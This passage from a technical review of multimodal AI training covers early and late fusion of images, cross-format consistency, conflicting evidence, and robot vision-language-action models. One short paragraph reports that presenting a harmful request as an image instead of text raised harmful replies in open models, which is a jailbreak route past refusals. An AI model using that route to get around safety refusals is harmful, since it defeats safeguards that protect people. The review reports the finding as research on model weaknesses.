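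Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma-4 all have an image encoder that processes the picture before it reaches the experts. This may be why Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL need so little further processing of image tokens, but it does not explain why Gemma-4 needs much more. The timing of visual training may also matter, since *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes Qwen3-VL as a late-fusion model.

### Delaying the images

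*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests when to introduce visual data by training five models on 1 trillion tokens each. The first trained on an even mixture of text and visual data throughout. The others started with 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text, then switched to the mixture.

A longer text phase improved language scores at first, but the gains had nearly stopped by 600 billion tokens. Performance on general image questions, text and chart reading, and vision-centric questions got steadily worse as the text phase grew longer, as did every measure of image generation. However, the model that started visual training earliest saw 500 billion visual tokens and the one that started latest saw only 100 billion, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of visual data.

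A larger experiment in the same paper compares two mixture-of-experts models trained on 2 trillion tokens, one with images from the start and one with images only in the last 40 percent of training. Both models are trained on the same number of visual tokens.

| Measure | Images from the start | Images in the last 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Text perplexity (lower is better) | 11.97 | 12.25 |
| Language benchmarks | 52.9 | 51.8 |
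| General image questions | 51.5 | 49.9 |
| Knowledge questions about images | 38.9 | 37.0 |
| Reading text and charts | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Vision-centric questions | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| GenEval | 0.467 | 0.471 |
| Denoising loss (lower is better) | 0.261 | 0.269 |

Early fusion still did better on most measures, but its average advantage on visual questions was only 0.8 points, and late fusion did slightly better on reading text and on GenEval. Much of the decline in the first experiment therefore probably came from having fewer images.

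Even this comparison changes more than timing. For the late-fusion model to train on the same number of images in less time, its final stage must have been mostly visual data. Half of 2 trillion tokens is 1 trillion, which would not fit into the last 800 billion unless the later batches were larger or the count left out the captions. A final stage with so little text could explain the late-fusion model's worse language scores.

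### Training one ability at a time

The same researchers also split training into three stages, one each for language, image understanding and image generation. They tried all six orders, again with 1 trillion tokens per model. Half the tokens went to language and a quarter to each visual task, as in the joint model used for comparison.

No order matched joint training on the visual tasks, not even those that put vision first, as in human development. The researchers repeated all six orders with replay, in which 12.5 percent of the data came from abilities trained earlier. Replay helped a little but left a large gap with joint training.

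The paper concludes that the modalities need to develop together, but forgetting is a simpler explanation for much of the result. A model that ends with language trains on no images for its last 500 billion tokens, or on very few if it uses replay. The paper's standard recipe also lowers the learning rate during training. If one such schedule covered all three stages, the model would have learned the last ability from small updates only. To show that joint development itself matters, the researchers would need to add a final stage with all the data mixed, so that every model finishes under the same conditions.

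### Weaker visual processing after late fusion

A further experiment looks for changes inside late-fusion models. The researchers took language models that had trained on 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text and gave each another 200 billion tokens, half text and half visual data. All five therefore saw the same number of visual tokens. Their image feed-forward layers also started from random weights, so none had a head start there. The team ran one version with image generation and another with captioning, and took four measurements:

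- During training, the image feed-forward layers produced smaller outputs in models that had started with more text.
- The same was true when the finished models generated or captioned images.
- The vectors for the two marker tokens around each image were shorter.
- The models directed less attention to image tokens, especially in the middle and later layers. For captioning, this was attention from the words to the image. For generation, it was attention between parts of the image.

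The paper calls this pattern "vision laziness" and proposes that a well-trained language model can often guess from the text instead of using the picture. It also shows pictures that the two large models described above generated when prompted for Italian noodles in three colours. The early-fusion model drew separate red, white and green portions, while the late-fusion model blended them.

The attention result is the strongest of the four, because a caption model that attends less to the picture has less chance to use it. The output sizes are harder to interpret, because the vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL produced outputs of ordinary size and were still dispensable. A small output therefore may not mean that a layer contributes little.

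Weight decay alone, rather than how the models use images, may explain the shorter marker vectors. The paper's recipe includes weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. The marker tokens never appear in text-only training, but if weight decay applied to their vectors, a longer text phase would still have shortened them. Replacing the pictures with blank images would test more directly whether late-fusion models rely less on the picture. If they do, their scores should fall less than those of early-fusion models.

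### When early and late fusion have the same budget

Liew and colleagues compared fusion times using a total of 56 billion tokens and the same amounts of text and captioned images in every schedule. An early-fusion model mixes them throughout. A later start uses up part of the text first, so captions make up a larger share of what remains. These are the results for their 1-billion-parameter model:

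| Text used before images arrive | Caption share afterwards | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag (text) | MME (images) | GQA (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 48.6% | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| Half | 63% | 0.930 | 3.079 | 47.0% | 71.2% | 41.6% |
| Three-quarters | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 45.7% | 70.9% | 41.6% |
| All | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 31.4% | 68.4% | 42.1% |

Early fusion gave the lowest text loss and late fusion the lowest caption loss. The scaling law explains both results by the share of captions in the final mixture. For the 300-million-parameter model, the penalty formula described earlier predicts that raising this share from 45 to 78 percent should eventually add 0.14 to the text loss, and the measured increase was 0.12. When the final stage contained no text, language ability collapsed, a much worse result than the formula predicts.

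The advantage of late fusion shrinks as models grow. The earliest and latest schedules differed in caption loss by 0.159 with 300 million parameters and by 0.095 with 1 billion. Liew and colleagues estimate that the early-fusion model would need about 39 billion extra caption tokens to catch up at the smaller size and 23 billion at the larger. The increase in text loss hardly depended on size, so early fusion becomes more attractive in larger models.

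Loss and benchmark scores agree for text but not for images. As text loss rose, accuracy fell on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The lower caption loss did not consistently improve scores on the image tests. Liew and colleagues suggest that visual questions require both language and vision, so a gain in one at the expense of the other may not help. Another possibility is that late fusion mainly teaches the style of captions. A model whose most recent training text was all captions should predict their wording well, even if it has not become better at recognising what the pictures show.

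One study avoided further training before its tests by combining each question with each possible answer into a statement and checking which statement was most likely under the model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trains its models on millions of instruction examples before testing them, which could hide or enlarge differences that arose in pretraining.

The two studies agree that early fusion is better for text when the amounts of data are equal. They disagree about visual loss, but they measure it on different tasks. Liew and colleagues find that late fusion has the lower loss when a model predicts captions, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* finds that early fusion does when a model denoises images. On visual questions, Liew and colleagues find no consistent difference and *Towards Physics* finds a small advantage for early fusion, so neither study provides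 evidence that late fusion helps a model understand images.

### Early and late within the network

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* also compares early and late fusion, but it uses the terms for depth in the network rather than time in training. Its early-fusion models feed image patches almost directly into the main transformer, while its late-fusion models first process them with a separate image encoder. Both train from random weights on all the data at once, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of introducing images later in training.

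Across 457 models, early and late fusion reached about the same loss for a given amount of computation. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory. After 300 billion tokens of pretraining and further training on instructions, early fusion averaged 47.6 percent accuracy on visual questions, late fusion 46.8 percent, and a mixture of experts with early fusion 48.2 percent. The order matched the losses, but the differences are small. A separate image encoder therefore isn't necessary for good visual performance, although a fully trained one can still save a developer work.

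A separate experiment in the paper tests timing by comparing a model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens. On captions, the model trained from scratch caught up in fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens. On text and on web pages that mix text with images, it may need up to 1 trillion. Training from scratch looks efficient if the comparison includes the 2 trillion text tokens, but a developer who already has the language model needs less additional training by starting from it.

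### How much interference comes from design

In Tong and colleagues' comparison, separate feed-forward layers lowered text perplexity by 0.80, about 5 percent. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, photographs raised text perplexity by only 0.4 percent once these layers were separate. The studies used different data, so their figures can't be combined to calculate the exact share of harm avoided, but they suggest that changing the architecture can prevent most of the harm images do to text. The timing of fusion has a smaller effect if the developer keeps enough text in the training mixture. Late fusion raised perplexity by about 2 percent in the 2-trillion-token experiment.

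Design cannot remove all interference without also removing transfer. When the researchers separated every component, neither modality harmed or helped the other. The remaining effects also depend on the data, since different caption styles can change text performance even when the architecture stays the same.

Design may matter less in larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, the advantage of a mixture of experts over a dense model narrowed as the models grew. The largest model in the controlled training experiments covered here had 51 billion parameters and used only about 1.5 billion of them per token. It is unclear whether separate layers would remove the interference that Khandelwal and colleagues measured between text and generated images, because their models also differ from the others in image format and training loss. Training on their data mixtures again with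 separate feed-forward layers would answer that question.

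## Whether a skill learned in one modality works in another

Most of the experiments so far measure whether training on one modality raises scores in another, not whether a model that can solve a problem in text can also solve it when that text is shown as an image. To test this second ability, researchers give a model the same question as text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two, and check whether its answers agree. A model can gain from joint training and still fail this test, because its text and image scores can both rise while it solves different problems in each format.

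### The same question in three formats

Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about school and university subjects, arithmetic word problems, and newly written systems of linear equations. They scored the answers in two ways:

consistency = questions with the same answer in all three formats / all questions

failure rate = questions solved in some formats but not all / questions solved in at least one format

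Agreement on a wrong answer also counts as consistent. To rule out misreading, the team had each model transcribe every image. The main scores include only questions where the model copied all letters and digits correctly.

Consistency ranged from 6.6 percent for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. Including the misread questions lowered no model's score by more than 1.6 points, so misreading seems to explain little of the inconsistency. The lowest scores partly reflect weak models. A model that guesses among four options gives the same answer all three times on only one question in 16, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny did little better than guessing on the university questions even when they were presented as text.

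The failure rate was 8.7 percent for GPT-5-mini and 8.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models from 2025, so the leading models of 2026 may do better. Some failures may come from ordinary instability, since rewording a text question can change a model's answer too.

The equations use only digits and the letters A to E, and these four models transcribed at least 99 percent of them perfectly:

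| Model | Same answer in all formats | Correct in text | Correct in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.1% | 87.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.7% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Phi-4 | 1.3% | 13.3% | 17.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about equally often in text and in images, but it gave the same answer in all three formats to only a quarter of the problems. It must therefore have solved different problems in different formats, which its average scores don't show. *MentisOculi* (2026) found a similar split in the outputs of unified models. When the models answered sliding-block puzzles both in text and by generating images, only one of the two answers was right for half of the easiest puzzles.

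### Misreading, missing knowledge and unused ability

A model that answers a question about an image incorrectly may have misread the image, may lack the necessary knowledge, or may have the knowledge but not use it. Asking the model to transcribe the image tests whether it can read it, and asking the same question in text tests whether it has the knowledge. If the model passes both tests, it most likely had the knowledge but didn't use it, although it might also read more carefully when it only has to transcribe.

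Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied such checks to seven models in *Reading, Not Thinking*. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6 percent of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K as text but only 30.7 percent as images. When it transcribed each image and then received the transcription as a new text question, it solved 94.8 percent. It could read the problems and do the arithmetic, but it mostly failed to do both when it answered directly from the image.

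This may be because the models often answered without working the problem out when they were given images. Qwen3-VL-8B's replies averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, and Pixtral-12B's averaged 115 and 23.

Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 wrong answers into categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and people reviewed. Calculation errors made up 11.1 percent of errors on text and 16.7 percent on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. The researchers conclude that image input leaves the model's knowledge intact. The transcription test supports this better than the error shares do, because if the total number of errors rises, a constant share means more factual errors.

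Their remedy is self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They collected the model's correct worked solutions to text problems, paired each with an image of the problem, and trained the model to produce the solution from the image. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on GSM8K images rose from 30.7 to 92.7 percent. Its text score rose only from 93.6 to 94.1 percent, so it probably learned little new arithmetic. Leaving wrong solutions in the training data made little difference, which suggests that the model mainly learned to write out its reasoning.

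In InternVL3-8B, the same training on arithmetic raised accuracy on images of general-knowledge questions from 33.9 to 68.0 percent. Accuracy on the text versions also rose, from 59.8 to 75.2 percent, so part of that gain was not specific to images.

Only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B lost much accuracy on GSM8K when the whole prompt was an image. GPT-5.2 scored 95.8 percent on text and 96.5 percent on images. On questions about scientific papers, all the models tested did better with images of the original pages than with text.

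The prompt can also matter more than whether a problem is presented as text or as an image. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only about a fifth of the GSM8K problems in either format. The same model solved over 80 percent of a closely related set in both formats when van Sprang and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step.

Van Sprang and colleagues found that most models' accuracy varied by no more than two points between fonts, whereas Sun and colleagues found differences of up to 47 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier study measured consistency rather than accuracy, but that study also reported accuracy for each font. The results more likely differ because Sun and colleagues included a handwriting font, which caused the largest losses.

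### Training reasoning in one format

If reasoning learned from text also works on images, training on text alone should raise visual scores. *X-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned only on general text outperformed earlier models trained with images, on both general and medical benchmarks. *Mage-VL* (2026) replaced the visual instruction examples in one stage of training with about the same number of tokens of mathematics and code in text. After reinforcement learning on multimodal problems, this version averaged 54.3 percent on 24 image benchmarks and beat the version with visual instructions on 19 of them. Text can therefore replace images in that stage, though not necessarily in the others.

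Higher scores on visual reasoning benchmarks don't show that a model's vision has improved. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision and reasoning separately and found that neither improved steadily from one training stage to the next, even as these scores rose.

*Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) offers a better-controlled comparison. Models were trained on easy problems in both formats and hard problems in only one, then tested on hard problems in the other. The amount of training data was the same whichever format included the hard problems.

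| Task | Hard training in text, test on images | Hard training on images, test in text |
|---|---|---|
| Table Readout | 73.2% | 86.0% |
| Visual Analogy | 35.4% | 85.6% |

Skills transferred in both directions, but better from images to text. This may be because a model has to extract the relations from an image before it can reason about them, whereas text states them. A model trained on hard images practises both extraction and reasoning, and needs only reasoning for text. Consistent with this, a model in *MIRROR* (2026) solved 29.6 percent of a set of problems when most of the information was in text but only 10.5 percent when most of it was in the image.

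Outside such synthetic tasks, the effect of visual training on text reasoning varies. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on image problems lowered scores on two text-only mathematics tests but raised them on two tests of general knowledge. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on visual reasoning examples raised scores on text-only science, mathematics and general-knowledge tests. Reinforcement learning without that fine-tuning transferred slightly less well, so the training method may account for part of the difference between the two papers' results.

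Mixing formats does not guarantee transfer either. In an experiment on a single problem, *MIRROR* found that reinforcement learning on a mixture of formats worked worse than training on one format alone.

### Visual skills in written problems

Some written problems would be much easier with a picture. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) uses computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order. The model must count the shapes of each kind, either from the code or from the finished drawing. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better with the drawing. With the code, they did about as well as the text-only models they were built from.

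Singh and colleagues looked for visual information inside the models by training simple classifiers to predict the number of shapes from the internal vectors for the code. The classifiers did no better on the models with vision than on the text-only ones.

They then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given only the code, to match the internal vectors the original model produced from the drawing. The training included neither the counting question nor its answers, and no drawing had more than four shapes. The copy still counted shapes from code more accurately than the original, even with up to eight shapes, though it gained less when the prompt included solved examples. Ordinary visual training had therefore left room for transfer, at least on this task.

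Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found evidence that some models do use visual structure when they read text. They calculated the direction *v* from a model's average image vector to its average text vector, scaled it to length 1, and removed it from the model's internal vectors *h* during text-only tasks:

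*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, this intervention lowered accuracy on following written directions by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. None of 101 random internal directions had a comparable effect. A matched text-only model, LLaMA-7B, lost only 2 points on the written-directions task, although it may use a different internal direction for the same function.

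A model can rely on visual structure without becoming more accurate, so these results are compatible with Singh and colleagues' finding. The effect also varied between models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction hardly affected performance on the directions task but reduced it on a task about coloured objects. The text-only Qwen models showed part of the effect before any visual training.

Training on images can improve a model's answers to text questions when the images teach the same content as the text. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on facts about fictional authors, presenting each question as text, as speech and as an image of the text. They then tested the models on reworded questions in text only.

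| Training | Recall of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Text only | 42.3% |
| Text with paraphrases | 54.6% |
| Text, speech and images | 57.5% |
| All of these | 73.9% |

These figures come from the version of the method that gives more weight to the formats with the highest loss. Paraphrases alone produced most of the gain that speech and images did, so much of the benefit may come from variety rather than anything specific to sound or vision.

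Kulshreshtha and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting what the model learns into content, which all versions of a question share, and surface features, which belong to one version. If both parts are equally strong and the surface features of different formats are unrelated, training on one format divides the learning equally between content and surface features. A reworded question with none of the same surface features therefore gets half the benefit. With three formats, the content helps with all three while each format's surface features help with only one, so the share rises to three-quarters.

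### Combining and weighing evidence

Models also struggle when a problem's facts are spread across modalities. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compose and Fuse*, gave four models short facts about a person as text, speech or diagrams, along with written rules for drawing a conclusion. When a rule required three facts, average accuracy was 94.6 percent with all three in text and 73.2 percent with all three in diagrams. With one fact in each modality, accuracy fell to 52.0 percent. Difficulty reading diagrams cannot explain this, because the models did better when every fact was a diagram.

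The models could identify the facts almost perfectly. In a simpler version with one relevant fact and several distractors, accuracy improved substantially when the models listed the facts first and then applied the rules in a separate step. As with Sun and colleagues' transcriptions, the models had both abilities but often failed to combine them in a single step.

When text and an image contradict each other, the answer depends partly on how strong each piece of evidence is. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, blurred images and replaced words in passages to vary this strength. They predicted a model's preference with the formula:

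*s* = β_T *e*_T + β_V *e*_V + π

Here *s* is positive if the model favours the text's answer and negative if it favours the image's. *e*_T and *e*_V are the evidence from the text and the image, each measured by showing the model that input alone, and π is the model's preference without either. Only the weights β_T and β_V are fitted. In four models, the formula explained 69 to 86 percent of the variation in preferences, including for combinations of blur and noise left out of the fit.

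A model can therefore give more weight to images than to text and still follow the text. On photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.68 times the weight of images, but the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong, so the text had about 1.9 times as much influence overall.

The formula has no term for the order of the sources, which can reverse a model's preference. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a text passage and an image of another passage, each supporting a different wrong answer. Swapping the order changed which format eight models favoured on one dataset and six on the other. In 12 of these 14 reversals, the model favoured whichever source came last, although Lee and colleagues call the preference essentially arbitrary.

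The results also varied with the dataset and with how the model processed images, so the models showed no general preference for text or images across the experiments. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 favoured images in every condition, and two LLaVA models always favoured text, though the strength of these preferences varied widely.

Format also affects whether models refuse harmful requests. In three open models, Lee and colleagues found that putting the entire request in an image instead of typing it raised the rate of harmful replies by an average of 11.6 percentage points.

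## Agents trained across many robots and environments

The models covered so far answer questions, write text or generate images. An agent also acts, and its network can handle those actions as one more modality. A robot's action is a short list of numbers, such as how far to move the hand in each direction and how far to close the gripper. A developer can round these numbers and turn them into tokens or write them out as ordinary text. The developer can also attach a separate network, called an action expert, that produces the numbers by denoising, much as an image generator does. A network that takes in images and instructions and returns actions in any of these ways is called a vision-language-action model.

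Actions are harder to learn from than text or images. People record most robot data by steering a robot by hand, so there is little of it for any one robot. Action formats also differ between robots. *Being-H0.5* (BeingBeyond team, 2026) uses one network to control five robots, of which the simplest can move in 6 independent ways and the most complex in 31.

The agent's own behaviour also affects what it sees next. A captioning model that writes a wrong word doesn't change the picture, but a robot that reaches slightly too far may knock something over and face a scene that appears nowhere in its training data. An agent that learns by trial and error has a related problem, because it collects only examples of failure until it succeeds.

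### Gato, RT-2 and Open X-Embodiment

DeepMind's Gato, introduced in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was a single transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Training on the whole mixture helped it learn some new control tasks from fewer demonstrations, but did not help it learn a new Atari game. It remained unclear which of the 604 tasks in the mixture had helped which others.

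Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started from a vision-language model pretrained on web data. The developers trained it to output robot actions as tokens and kept web data in the training mix. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as earlier robot models. The web data helped the robot recognise things and interpret instructions, but did not teach it new movements.

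The Open X-Embodiment collaboration (2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. When a laboratory had little data of its own, a small model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 percent more often than the laboratory's own model. Only a much larger model gained from the pool when the laboratory had plenty of data, as capacity competition would predict. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, point out that such results do not show what the robots shared, which could be movements, general strategies or just greater tolerance of varied images.

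### Predicting the next view

General training can also help an agent predict the results of its actions. A network that makes such predictions is called a world model. Tong and colleagues trained their model to generate the view after a robot's movement, given four frames from the robot's camera and the movement written as text. To plan a route to a place shown in a goal image, a search procedure draws 120 random sequences of eight movements and uses the model to predict the final view from each. It then averages the five sequences whose final views look most like the goal. The error is the difference between this planned path and the path the robot took in the original recording.

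Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of other data planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Plain video helped most, but captioned images and text helped too. The researchers then fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1 to 25 percent. Performance levelled off at about 1 percent, or 2 billion tokens. They conclude that the model learns to predict the effects of movement mainly from general training.

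The 1 percent figure understates the need for action data because some of the video that replaced the navigation recordings came with written descriptions of the actions. That video was from a collection of about 12 million clips that an AI model had labelled. The result with plain video is stronger evidence because that video has no action labels. But some of its advantage may come from replacing repeated recordings with new material, as in the same team's experiment with visual questions.

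The model also generated plausible views for commands such as "get out of the shadow!", which are unlike the numerical movements in the navigation data. The evidence is a set of examples, and the model may have learned to follow such commands from the clips with actions described in words. All the planning tests used recorded routes, so they do not show whether a robot could recover from its own mistakes.

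The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot models that build on the same idea. One of them, GR-2, learns to generate video before it learns to act.

### Sixteen walking robots

To measure transfer between robots, researchers have to train each robot both alone and together with the others. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) does this with 16 simulated walking robots: nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. It uses offline reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of recordings with rewards and never tries out an action. Unlike plain imitation, this method can favour the better actions in a mediocre recording. The shared network takes a description of every joint and foot as input, so it can control robots with different numbers of joints and feet.

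Each robot contributed a million time steps. When all of these came from expert walkers, joint training barely changed the average return (total reward), which was 63.30 for separate networks and 63.35 for the shared one. In another dataset, 70 percent of the steps came from an early phase in which the robots still walked badly. The averages were again close, at 39.4 for separate networks and 37.6 for the shared one, but joint training greatly changed the returns of some robots.

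| Robot | Legs | Return when trained alone | Return when trained with all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger | 4 | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| NAO | 2 | 91.6 | 86.4 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.9 | 0.9 |

Data from robots with similar bodies made up for poor recordings. All the large gains were in four-legged robots that had learned little from their own recordings. The other five four-legged robots had learned well from their own recordings alone, and the added data hardly changed their returns.

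Abe and colleagues attribute the collapse of the G1 and H1, both humanoids, to the small number of similar robots in the dataset. That cannot fully explain it, because two smaller humanoids, NAO and OP3, lost only 4 to 6 percent. The other robots' data did help the G1 in a separate experiment, where a network pretrained on the other 15 robots learned to control it faster than one trained from scratch.

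The paper proposes that gradient conflict caused the losses. More pairs of robots had opposing gradients (negative cosine similarity) when the data were poorer or the bodies more varied. Among the six robots whose return changed by more than 10, the change correlated at 0.815 with how well a robot's gradient agreed with the others. But across all 16 robots, the correlation calculated from the published values is about 0.28, so average gradient agreement explains little of the overall pattern.

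To reduce this conflict, they group robots with similar bodies. They describe each robot as a graph of its torso, joints and feet, and group the robots by how much their graphs differ. The part of the network that estimates how good an action is still learns from all the robots at once. But they update the policy, which chooses the actions, separately for each group, in random order, so gradients from a humanoid and a four-legged robot no longer cancel each other within an update, though they still change the same weights.

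Grouping raised the average return from 37.6 to 52.0. Random groups reached only 38.7, and a simple division based mainly on the number of legs reached 34.5. But updating separately for each group also increases the number of updates. When the ordinary method took as many steps on smaller batches, it reached 44.2, so the extra updates may account for almost half of the gain.

On the two datasets dominated by poor walking, grouping improved the ordinary method by 34 percent on average, and PCGrad, a gradient surgery method, improved it by 7 percent. None of the methods compared tuned a fixed weight for each robot, although tuning fixed weights performed as well as gradient surgery in Xin and colleagues' translation experiments.

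### Matching demonstrations across robots

Grouping limits interference between robots with different bodies, but it does not help them learn from each other. Yang and colleagues tested whether paired data could help, where a pair is two robots performing the same task with the same objects in the same layout, ideally along similar paths. They started from an existing vision-language-action model, π0.5, and gave it 50 demonstrations per task from the target robot, none of which showed the test situation. They then added demonstrations from other robots. The training method stayed the same, so pairing changed only the demonstrations used.

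More variety in camera angles and scene appearance raised success by an average of 17 percent, while more variety in grippers and arms raised it only from 42 to 44 percent. When grippers and arms differed, paired demonstrations did better than unpaired ones by an average of 23 percent. This suggests that varied images teach a model to ignore irrelevant details, but that it needs paired demonstrations to learn how one robot's movements correspond to another's.

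Replacing part of the Open X-Embodiment data with pairs raised success by an average of 19 percent in simulation and 22.5 percent on real robots. Some of this gain may come from the setting rather than the pairing, since the team collected the pairs in conditions close to those of the test. Models trained on another public dataset, BRIDGE, failed every attempt at two tasks. After the team added pairs, the models succeeded in up to 75 percent of attempts at putting a strawberry in a pot and up to 65 percent of attempts at stacking blocks.

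Another approach is to map different action formats to a common one. *Being-H0.5* assigns the movements of human hands and 30 kinds of robot to shared slots, so that movements with the same function always use the same slot. The model was trained on 16,000 hours of human video, 14,000 hours of robot data and the equivalent of 5,000 hours of images with text.

The team then trained it on ten tasks across five real robots and tested some pairings of robot and task for which there were no demonstrations. For example, a humanoid called Adam-U had no demonstrations of opening a drawer, scanning a package or stacking blocks in order of colour, though other robots did. It carried out recognisable parts of these tasks and sometimes completed them. The team describes the success rate as low but above zero and gives no figure, so the result shows that such transfer is possible but not how reliable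 it is. Adam-U's own training tasks included picking up and placing objects, so it may have needed to learn only the order of the steps from the other robots.

### Protecting a pretrained backbone

Most of these robot models start from a vision-language model, called the backbone, and training on actions could damage its existing knowledge. A new action expert starts with random weights, and its gradients can disturb the backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes blocking those gradients. The action expert can still use the backbone's keys and values through attention, but its loss cannot change the weights that produce them. The backbone is trained to predict actions as tokens, with a separate loss. The paper recommends blocking the gradients only in combination with this second loss, without which the backbone would learn nothing about actions.

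Later work reports benefits from blocking gradients from the action expert to the backbone. In *LabVLA* (2026), which trains robots for scientific laboratories, these gradients made the backbone worse at following instructions and locating rare instruments. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) reports that two models, π0.5-KI and π0.6, kept their ability to follow language when developers blocked the gradients.

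These models used the block and the token loss together, so either could be responsible for the benefit. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) separates them in experiments on driving and robot manipulation. Blocking the gradients made little difference when the token loss was used, but gave substantially worse results when it was not. The backbone therefore needs to learn about actions from either the token loss or the action expert's loss, and much of the benefit attributed to the block may come from the token loss. The block could still protect abilities that these experiments do not measure, such as recognising a rare instrument.

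### The same puzzles as text and as images

Reinforcement learning can also train one agent on many games and puzzles, called environments. The agent produces its own training data and learns what works only from attempts that earn a reward. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, tested whether the format of the environments affects how well one agent can learn from several of them together. They built each of six environments in two versions with identical rules, one that described the situation in text and one that showed it as an image. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on each environment alone and on all six together. The table shows accuracy in percent.

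| Environment | Text, alone | Text, mixed | Images, alone | Images, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition table | 37.5 | 36.1 | 27.8 | 26.1 |
| Mini Sudoku | 82.1 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 59.1 |
| Counting rectangles | 61.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 51.5 |
| Rotating a matrix | 92.0 | 93.3 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Reading a matrix in a spiral | 93.7 | 94.9 | 43.5 | 40.8 |
| Questions about noughts and crosses | 55.8 | 52.6 | 45.1 | 39.3 |
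| Average | 70.4 | 69.5 | 48.4 | 43.2 |

Mixing environments lowered average accuracy by 1.3 percent with text and by 10.7 percent with images. Mini Sudoku accounts for almost half of the loss with images, but accuracy in the other five environments still fell by about 8 percent on average. The gradients of different environments also varied more in direction with images, and several pairs conflicted strongly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that visual input amplifies conflict between environments even when the logic stays the same.

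Another possible explanation is the amount of practice. Every run used 7,680 training samples, so each environment received about a sixth as many in the mixed run as it did alone. Before training, the model averaged 46.5 percent in text and 22.1 percent with images. It had more to learn with images, so losing five-sixths of the practice would hurt it more there even without conflict. A fair test would give each environment the same number of samples in the mixed run as it received alone.

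Training in one environment could also improve performance in another. In the image format, training only on rotating a matrix raised accuracy on reading a matrix in a spiral from 18.8 to 45.8 percent, more than training on the spiral task itself did. The mixed model did better than the untrained model on all six environments in both formats.

In another experiment, the team kept practice constant at 256 samples per environment while increasing the number of visual environments. Success on 20 familiar environments peaked at 66.3 percent with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1 percent with 160. On 30 unfamiliar environments, it peaked at 36.4 percent with 60 and fell to 23.6 percent with 160. Less practice per environment cannot explain these declines. The experiment had no text version, so it does not show whether images make the declines worse.

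Choosing the environments carefully helped. Zhu and colleagues selected 30 from a pool of 200, favouring those that required new abilities and avoiding those with similar demands or opposing gradients. On unfamiliar single-step puzzles, the model trained on these 30 succeeded 21.0 percent of the time, compared with 20.5 percent for a model trained on 170 environments with more than five times as much data. On multi-step tasks, it scored 12.2, compared with 9.8. When the team ignored gradient conflict in the selection, the scores fell to 18.5 and 6.8. Gradient conflict may therefore be more useful for choosing training data than for predicting a finished model's performance, though this comparison rests on a single selection of environments.

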